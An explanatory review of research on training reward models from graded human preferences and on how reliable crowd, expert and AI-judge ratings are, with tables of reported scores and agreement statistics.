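Training methods can push the reward model in opposite directions when a rater marks an answer "slightly better" and the model already scores it much higher than the other. At a score gap of 2, a soft label of 0.75 narrows the gap, because the model's predicted probability that the answer is preferred is above 0.75. Margins and weights widen the gap further, so they don't use the "slightly better" rating to limit it.

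### Learning the thresholds between strengths

Afsharrad and colleagues let the training data determine where one strength ends and the next begins. Their approach resembles the graded-response model, with the reward gap as the true value and one set of thresholds for all raters:

P(a given strength) = 1 / (1 + e^(gap − upper threshold)) − 1 / (1 + e^(gap − lower threshold))

Suppose "slightly better" covers reward gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. At a gap of 0.5, the formula gives a 23% chance of that grade, and the label pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.23. The push stops at a gap of 1, in the middle of the range, and reverses above it. Training also moves the thresholds, so if raters say "slightly better" about pairs with large reward gaps, the range for that grade shifts upwards.

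Learning rewards and thresholds together creates a problem of scale. If the reward model already places every training pair in the right range, doubling all the rewards and thresholds always lowers the loss. The researchers prove that training then has no finite solution, and they add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human preferences from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven grades from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another public test. Averaging their published scores over the six combinations of language model and dataset gives:

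| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, separate for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Learned thresholds, separate, with a different loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The first version requires "slightly better" and "slightly worse" to be equally far from a tie, and it had the best average on both tests. The other two versions did no better than fixed margins, so learning the thresholds isn't enough by itself to improve on them. The first version beat all three fixed methods in only 7 of the 12 comparisons.

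These differences may be partly due to chance, since the researchers used a single random seed. In a separate test, they changed different proportions of the training grades by one level. The RewardBench score was 84.3% with the original grades, 80.8% with three quarters of them changed and 84.6% with all of them changed. Adding more errors is unlikely to have raised the score, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs for other reasons.

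The clearest evidence that real raters' grades can help comes from a comparison with plain binary labels, using one language model and the HelpSteer2 dataset. The binary version ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, while the graded version with learned thresholds ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer. The average reward gap on the wrongly ranked pairs also fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in the gap may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the penalty on large thresholds also keeps rewards small.

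Learned thresholds also helped predict how strongly people preferred an answer. On 448 test pairs, the reward model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The fixed methods, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

### When raters use "slightly better" differently

Thresholds shared by all raters can't correct for differences between them. Suppose two people agree about which answers are better, but one always says "slightly better" and the other always says "significantly better". With soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95, the first person's judgements lead to reward gaps of 1.1 and the second's to gaps of 2.9. If researchers assign similar pairs to them at random and in equal numbers, the gaps settle at about 1.7. But if the first person judges all the programming questions, the gaps between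 programming answers will be too small, and the language model will learn less from those answers.

A rater who is always one level too cautious makes errors that don't cancel out. The test in which Afsharrad and colleagues changed grades by one level doesn't cover this kind of error. They call the changes "systematic", but each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors mostly cancelled out.

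Calculating the strength of preference from two separate scores removes only some of these differences between raters. For HelpSteer2, *Diverging Preferences* subtracts a rater's overall score for one answer from their score for the other, and counts a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. The subtraction cancels out a strict rater's tendency to give low scores, but a rater who uses only the scores 3 and 4 can't express a significant preference.

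Researchers could estimate separate thresholds for each rater if everyone judged enough pairs. MultiPref's 227 crowd workers averaged about 175 judgements each and had only two strengths of preference to choose from. That could be enough to estimate how readily a typical worker says "significantly better", although this would still be hard to estimate for workers who judged few pairs.

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of each rater's own grades, so it doesn't need to estimate thresholds. If a rater calls one preference clear and another slight, ResponseRank trains the reward model to give the clear one a larger reward gap. It doesn't compare grades between raters. A rater who gives every pair the same strength provides no information about strength, but their choices still count as ordinary binary labels.

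They tested this on MultiPref, repeating the training 30 times with different splits of the data. Using each rater's stated strength of preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over plain binary labels, which was not statistically significant. Measuring strength by the agreement among the four raters of each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The researchers suggest that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy, and that the method could use few of these reports because it needs pairs with different grades from the same rater.

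When the measure was agreement among raters, the reward model matched the binary version's RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. A project that uses one rater per pair wouldn't save any judgements this way, because measuring agreement took four raters per pair.

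## How reliable non-expert feedback on AI output is

People can rate AI output consistently with either a graded scale or yes-or-no answers, if the question is clear and the items differ enough. Agreement on whether a reply is harmful or gives good advice can be poor in both formats, even among experts. Some of this disagreement is error, but some reflects real differences of opinion that an average or a majority vote would hide.

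### The same items on different scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students each score the same 150 items on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), in sessions about a week or more apart. The items, 25 from each of six public test sets, involved rating the quality of a summary or a chatbot's answer, the toxicity of a statement, or the similarity of two sentences. The table gives the ICC for the mean of all 12 students. The last column gives the ICC for one student, estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

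| What the students scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | One student, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity of a statement | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.63 |
| Response to a moral dilemma | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.61 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.53 |
| Quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.43 |
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.38 |
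| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.65 |

Reliability depended much more on the task than on the scale. For all 150 items together, the estimated reliability of one student's ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 across the three scales. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.38 for truthfulness to 0.79 for sentence similarity. No scale was the most reliable for every task, and with 25 items per task, some of the differences between scales are probably due to chance.

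The 0–10 scale had the lowest overall reliability, but almost all of the drop came from the six men. Their ICC was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 and 0.898 on the other two, while the women's stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. With only six men, one or two erratic raters could have caused it.

The students could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale didn't have fewer levels than the others. The experiment therefore tested how the numbers on a scale affect ratings. It didn't include a yes-or-no version.

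In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal workings of an Italian language model to stop it from repeating falsehoods, then had two annotators independently judge whether its answers had improved. The annotators chose the same one of five labels for 68% of the answers (kappa 0.54) and agreed on the underlying yes-or-no distinction for 84% (kappa 0.68).

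The experiment used 25 prompts, and these percentages correspond to 17 and 21 of 25 answers, so the whole difference appears to come from four answers. Merging labels can never reduce percentage agreement, so the rise in kappa is better evidence. But with 25 answers, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.14, as large as the rise. The result is consistent with the medical tests but adds little evidence to them.

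Neither comparison used a large crowd. Graduate students may be more careful than online workers and more familiar with AI systems, and two annotators are too few to estimate how much a typical pair of people would disagree.

### Crowd workers' grades and yes-or-no answers

Online workers have graded AI-written sentences fairly consistently. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had an AI model write 600 sentences ranging from negative to positive and 600 with varying levels of toxicity. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Ten people rated the sentiment of each sentence in the first set, and 15 rated the toxicity of each sentence in the second, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

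Alpha measures agreement between individual raters, much like a single-rater ICC. If alpha is treated as a single-rater ICC, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.98 for the mean of ten sentiment scores and 0.97 for the mean of 15 toxicity scores. The sentences were deliberately varied, which makes high reliability easier to reach. The crowd's mean also served as the correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have given similar scores.

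For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited people on Prolific to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. People wrote the comments, but the task resembles checking AI output for harmful language. In an early trial with a single yes-or-no question, agreement was very low (kappa = 0.175).

The researchers then split the question in two. Raters first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Alpha was 0.49 for 200 comments that all six raters judged and 0.43 for 950 comments with three raters each. The raters agreed more on what a comment was about (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49).

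Both versions had yes-or-no answers, so having fewer answer options can't explain the improvement. The clearer definition probably does, although the trials may also have differed in other ways. Raters can agree less on an unclear binary question than on a clear graded one.

It might seem surprising that agreement was higher for toxicity on seven levels (0.68) than for hostility on two (0.43 to 0.49). Much of this gap could come from how the figures are calculated. Suppose two people's toxicity scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.68. If researchers split both people's scores in the middle into "toxic" and "not toxic", the correlation between the resulting verdicts is

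(2 / π) × arcsin(0.68) = 0.48

The split doesn't change the two people's impressions, but it discards how far each one was from the cutoff. The crowd in the hostility study may therefore have understood its task about as well as the crowd in the toxicity study.

### Crowds and experts

In the hostility study, an expert judged 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement rose to 96.3% on comments where the crowd had been unanimous, so most of the 14 disagreements were about comments that had also divided the crowd.

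The crowd's majority vote agreed with the expert more closely (kappa 0.73) than individual raters did (0.65 on average). Pairs of crowd raters agreed less with each other, with an average kappa of 0.47. Independent errors would produce this pattern if the expert made fewer of them than the crowd raters did.

Hakimi and colleagues used a crowd of six raters, chosen from eight recruits by a qualifying test. They had only one expert, so the study can't show who was right when the expert and the crowd disagreed. Checking whether raters are unanimous is still a practical way to decide which items need an expert, but it doesn't catch errors that every rater makes. The expert disagreed with about one in 27 unanimous verdicts.

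Agreement also depended on the topic. Pairs of raters agreed on 56% to 69% of comments in the most contested groups and on over 90% in the clearest ones.

Experts can agree with each other less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same detailed guide, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the aspect. For one aspect, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than expected by chance.

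The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some were consistently harsher than others, which explains part of the low agreement, and researchers could correct for this.

If the published ICCs are for one psychiatrist's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that researchers would need to average the scores of eight psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.75 for the most reliable aspect, and of 32 for the least reliable. The formula assumes that the disagreement is random, but in interviews the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. Jafari and colleagues describe three approaches: putting safety first, trying to keep the person engaged, and giving more weight to culture.

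Suppose a reply urges a user to call an emergency line and ends the conversation. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might rate it 5, and one who worries about losing the person's trust might rate it 2. The mean of 3.5 would suggest a mediocre reply, which neither psychiatrist thinks it is. Adding more psychiatrists would make the mean more stable, but it wouldn't reflect either view any better.

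The mental health study shows that professional training and shared instructions don't guarantee a usable reference standard. Comparing it with the TikTok study doesn't show that experts are worse than crowds, because neither study gave both groups the same task. The psychiatrists graded long replies on several aspects, while the TikTok raters answered two specific questions about short comments. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree.

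### When people disagree with themselves

Raters may also lack a settled view of their own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public data sets for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains people's scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

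PRISM examined 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, and another 14 to people forming a view on the spot and weighing different considerations each time. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These explanations are interpretations of the scores, and carelessness could explain some of the cases.

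PluriHarms included three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. People scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

These inconsistencies could affect which requests count as harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

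The paper's abstract describes the 13-point difference as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but its results section describes it as the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated equally many requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or about 7 points. If typical scores for requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 7-point shift would change about 7% of verdicts. In fact, 18.6% changed, which suggests that many requests had scores close to the cutoff, where a small shift can change a binary verdict. Some close verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had removed the same number of raters at random.

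PluriHarms raters scored harm from 0 to 100, so the majority verdicts presumably came from splitting those scores at a cutoff. Both the scores and these verdicts were unstable, but the result doesn't show how people would have answered a direct yes-or-no question.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores is evidence against purely random error. However, the limits of the scale could partly explain this link. A rater who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't score two of those requests 15 points apart, so the rater counts as consistent even without reading the requests. The same applies near 0, but if more raters stayed near the top than near the bottom, consistent raters would have higher average scores. Removing inconsistent raters would then partly mean removing people who used more of the scale.

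People's choices can also contradict their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score. Pairwise preferences and graded scores of the same AI answers could therefore train a reward model in opposite directions, even if each format gave repeatable results.

Raters can be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators scored the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. When they rescored pairs after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, they gave the same score for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was only 0.33. For similarity of form, which covers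 layout and style, they repeated their scores about as often (18 of 24), but alpha was 0.61.

The annotators evidently had different ideas of what makes two answers similar in meaning, and each applied their own fairly consistently. Removing inconsistent raters wouldn't reduce that kind of disagreement. The study measured similarity rather than quality, and 24 repeats are too few for precise figures.

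### Error or difference of opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause of disagreement. They would exclude or give less weight to answers from people with no real preference, rewrite questions that people interpret differently, and keep stable preferences even when these conflict. Researchers can identify some answers that reflect no real preference by repeating questions, but they can't use repetition to detect that one person consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

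Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that it is not mostly inattention that ordinary screening would remove. They also found that personal characteristics such as age or ideology did little to predict it. These errors may still average out in large data sets or make little difference to the trained model, and the researchers accept that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

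Whether researchers should remove disagreement also depends on why they asked people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, they can provide evidence, or they can represent the public and have some authority over how a model behaves. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community believes, and these need different treatment:

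| What raters are for | Who should rate | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the designers' standards | People likely to answer as the designers would | Yes, especially agreement with the designers' own answers | Usually the majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | The majority verdict can be reasonable |
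| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily | The vote share |
| Representing the public | A random or representative sample | Not necessarily | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The wording of a question can suggest to raters that they are giving evidence about a fact ("Is this statement true?"), judging how a community would react ("Would most people find this offensive?"), or helping to decide what the system can produce ("Should the system be able to produce this?").

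The same data can therefore require different methods, depending on their purpose. If 60% of raters call a joke offensive, a company applying its own written policy can treat the other 40% as mistaken and check some of their answers against the policy. A company that wants to know how the public would react should report the 60% figure.

Removing inconsistent raters is easier to justify when ratings are used to check facts than when they are used to measure public opinion. Someone who gives the same factual claim opposite scores provides poor evidence about whether it is true. But when raters represent the public, those who change their minds may accurately reflect an undecided population, and removing them could leave a group with stronger opinions than the public has.

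The roles are harder to separate for the psychiatrists' scores. Whether a reply makes a suicidal person safer is a factual question, and outcomes could in principle show which approach works, but someone reading a single reply can't observe its outcome. Until researchers have evidence about outcomes, keeping the three psychiatrists' scores separate preserves information that a mean would lose.

### AI judges and rating scales

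Developers often use language models as judges in place of people, and the models' ratings also depend on the scale. Li and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer recent, give ratings on their three scales. After converting all scores to the same range, they measured how closely each model's scores agreed across scales. The average ICC was 0.96 for moral dilemmas but 0.74 for the quality of chatbot answers, where it ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 across models.

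The models' combined scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale, with an ICC of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. These gaps are small. Changing the randomness of one model's answers made a larger difference, moving its agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale between 0.704 and 0.784.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten newer models and found that finer scales worked slightly better. On the scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, the models' scores differed from the crowd's mean by an average of 0.44 points on a seven-point range, versus 0.55 on the coarser ones. Together, the two studies give no reason to prefer one scale for every task, and both found large differences between models.

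Changing only the rating scale moved a model judge's average score by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and highly toxic. A human crowd could make the same mistake. More detailed instructions reduced the models' error.

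Yes-or-no verdicts from AI judges also depend on how researchers set the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the judges 600 answers to difficult exam questions, together with the correct answers, and asked whether each was right. Detailed instructions barely changed accuracy but made the judges stricter, reducing the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments hostile when Hakimi and colleagues asked one question, and 21.8% when they asked two.

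The judges' average accuracy of 96.5% on the exam answers partly reflects how the researchers defined a correct verdict. They tested 60 judges, each a combination of a model and instructions. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges therefore counted as correct, and average accuracy on those 553 answers had to be at least 90%.

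An AI judge can also score answers almost identically each time while agreeing poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the mean scores of nine people. The other did so for 92.3% of answers, and its correlation was 0.340. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for judgements of quality, so the comparison might have been less clear with another group of raters. The models were also much weaker than the best current judges.

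### Wrong answers that persuade, and raters who copy from AI

Non-experts who can't check an answer may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Truthfulness had the lowest reliability of the six tasks that the graduate students scored, and Li and colleagues note that answers in this task are hard to score without further context or a reference answer. Low agreement is at least a sign that something is wrong, but if an answer misled most raters in the same way, their agreement would be high.

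If most raters prefer a well-written wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Graded scores would have the same problem, because raters who believe the wrong answer would also score it highly. Giving raters a reliable source to check would help more than changing the scale, because it would provide information they lack.

Raters who use AI tools can make the same errors as one another, even when the tools make each of them more accurate. Suppose nine people judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. If three of them instead copy the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, the raters' average accuracy rises to 73%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 88%.

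The loss is greater in a large crowd:

| Share of raters who copy the chatbot | Average accuracy of one rater | Majority of nine right | Majority of a very large crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| One third | 73% | 88% | 80% |

If a third of a large crowd copies a chatbot and 70% of the rest judge correctly, only 47% of the crowd is right when the chatbot is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. At that accuracy, once more than about 29% of a very large crowd copies the chatbot, the majority is right only when the chatbot is. Using several chatbots would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and Kohli's experiments found that language models share many of their errors.

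Copying scores from an AI model also distorts grades. Tiwari's two AI judges scored answers an average of 23 and 10 points higher than people did. If a third of a crowd copied the first judge's scores, the crowd's mean would rise by about 8 points out of 100. Agreement within the crowd could also rise, because people who copy from the same model give nearly identical scores. Repeating questions wouldn't reveal the copying, since the first judge gave the same score almost every time.
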